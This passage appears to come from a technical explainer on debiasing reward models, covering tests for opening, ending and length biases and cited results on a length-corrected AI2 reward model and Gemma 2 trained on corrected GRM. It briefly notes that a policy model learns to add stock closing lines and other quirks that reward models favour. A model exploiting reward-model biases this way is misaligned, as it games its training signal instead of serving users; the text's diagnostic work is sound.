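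The developer should report this accuracy separately for pairs in which the better response has the better opening and pairs in which it has the worse one. If accuracy rises on the second group and falls by as much on the first, the model has probably started to penalise good openings. Corrections for length can cause the same kind of problem. *One Bias After Another* tested a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers. The model chose a correct solution over a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct one was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was wordy.

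To check whether the correction has created a bias towards endings, the developer can add the same neutral sentence to the start of some responses and the end of others. Suppose that before the correction, the sentence raises the score by 0.6 at the start and 0.2 at the end. If it raises the score by 0.2 in both places afterwards, the result is good. If it raises the score by 0.1 at the start and 0.5 at the end, the bias has moved. The test should also include real closing lines, such as an offer of further help, because a language model would learn to add these.

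Side effects may show up only after a language model has trained on the corrected scores. Shinoda and colleagues corrected GRM for length in two ways and used it to train Gemma 2. The average number of exclamation marks per answer rose from 0.50 to 0.66 with the fixed penalty and to 0.62 with the estimated length effect removed. A final check is therefore to train one copy of a small model with the old reward model and another with the new one, then count how often each copy's responses begin and end with stock phrases.
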